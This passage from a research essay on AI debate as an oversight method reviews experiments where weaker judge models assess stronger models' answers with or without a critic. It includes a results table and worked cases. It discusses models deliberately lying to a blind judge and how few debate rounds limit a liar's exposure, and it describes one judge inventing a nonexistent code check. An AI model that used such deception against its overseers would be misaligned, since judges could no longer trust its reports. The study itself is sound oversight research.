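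Some evidence suggests that it helps to question a liar or make them commit to an answer. The consultant who claimed that an AI had beaten a Go professional in 1996 became evasive when the judge asked for names. In the digit game, liars won less often when they had to commit to a digit at the start. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. However, the digit game used genuine pixels and Khan and colleagues used verified quotations, so only the Go example, a single case, shows a judge succeeding through questions alone.

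Most of the other evidence is discouraging. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' consultancies could ask questions but often failed to get the key evidence. In the self-play experiment, debates with rebuttals were no more accurate than single-turn debates. In preliminary tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy. Removing the rebuttals also made little difference. Where debate had helped, the judge gave the same verdict without them 94 to 99 percent of the time.

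These experiments give little reason to expect that ordinary follow-up questions will be enough to expose a liar. They don't refute the reply, though, because a few short rounds give a liar little chance to contradict itself, and none of the experiments tests a blind judge questioning a model that is deliberately lying about an image.

It might work better for the judge to ask two copies of the same debater an unexpected question without letting either see the other's answer. Both copies can look at the umbrella if it is real, but each has to guess what the other will make up if it is invented. This could still fail because copies of the same model may invent the same detail, and honest copies may misread the picture in different ways.

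### Critiques that a judge checks or takes on trust

In Elasky and colleagues' main experiment, the judge could see both the problem and the answer, so it had something to check. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, the critic, independently assessed whether the answer was right and explained its assessment. A weaker model, the judge, then labeled the answer correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, there was no critic, and the proposer defended its answer.

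Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer the rule behind a set of colored grids. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

They also reviewed transcripts of the judge's correct verdicts to see whether it had verified the answer, for example by working through the problem itself, or had only summarized the participants' claims. The table shows how many macro-F1 points debate added over consultancy and how often the judge verified the answer under each protocol.

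| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge verified in consultancy | Judge verified in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

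The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are not. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B is partly due to the prompt, since the gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues explain in their companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that the original prompt encouraged skepticism, which made the judge reject many correct answers and lowered the consultancy score.

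Where debate helped, the judge approved incorrect answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Like Kenton and colleagues, they consider approving an incorrect answer the more important kind of error.

The companion post describes one success in detail. The task was to build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n. The true minimum is 2n − 1, reached by attaching all the other nodes to the root. With three nodes, the subtrees have sizes 3, 1 and 1, so the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge traced the sample inputs and approved the program when there was no critic. When there was one, the judge worked out the minimum itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and saw that the program accepted an impossible request.

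In one of the failures, the proposer's program gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case, but the code had no such case. The judge rejected the critic's objection with high confidence, even though it could have tested the objection by reading a few lines of the code.

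Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treats the critique as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarize. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. They present this only as a hypothesis because they had just five pairings.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic's opinion without checking it would have done about as well. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than a judge that saw only the answer, so copying it would not have helped. To test the second condition separately, researchers would need a critic that is much better than the judge and a judge that doesn't verify.

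Copying would have been safe because the critic gave its own view and was free to agree with the proposer. If a critic were rewarded for getting answers rejected, the judge would have to check its objections or risk rejecting correct answers. Verification therefore probably matters most with dishonest critics, which the experiment didn't include.

For a question about an image, a sighted debater can easily meet the first condition, since it usually knows more about the picture than a blind judge. The judge can't meet the second condition for claims about what the picture shows. It can work out that a tree with three nodes has a minimum sum of 5, but not where the blue umbrella is. If it tries to verify the umbrella's position, it may invent a check, as gpt-oss-20B did, or accept the description that sounds more likely.

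The judge can still check a debater's reasoning, but bad reasoning doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final answer through illogical steps. This also happened on olympiad problems released within the previous few months, so they doubt that memorization explains it. If it also happens with images, the difference in consistency between correct and mistaken debaters could be smaller than the 20 points in the umbrella example.
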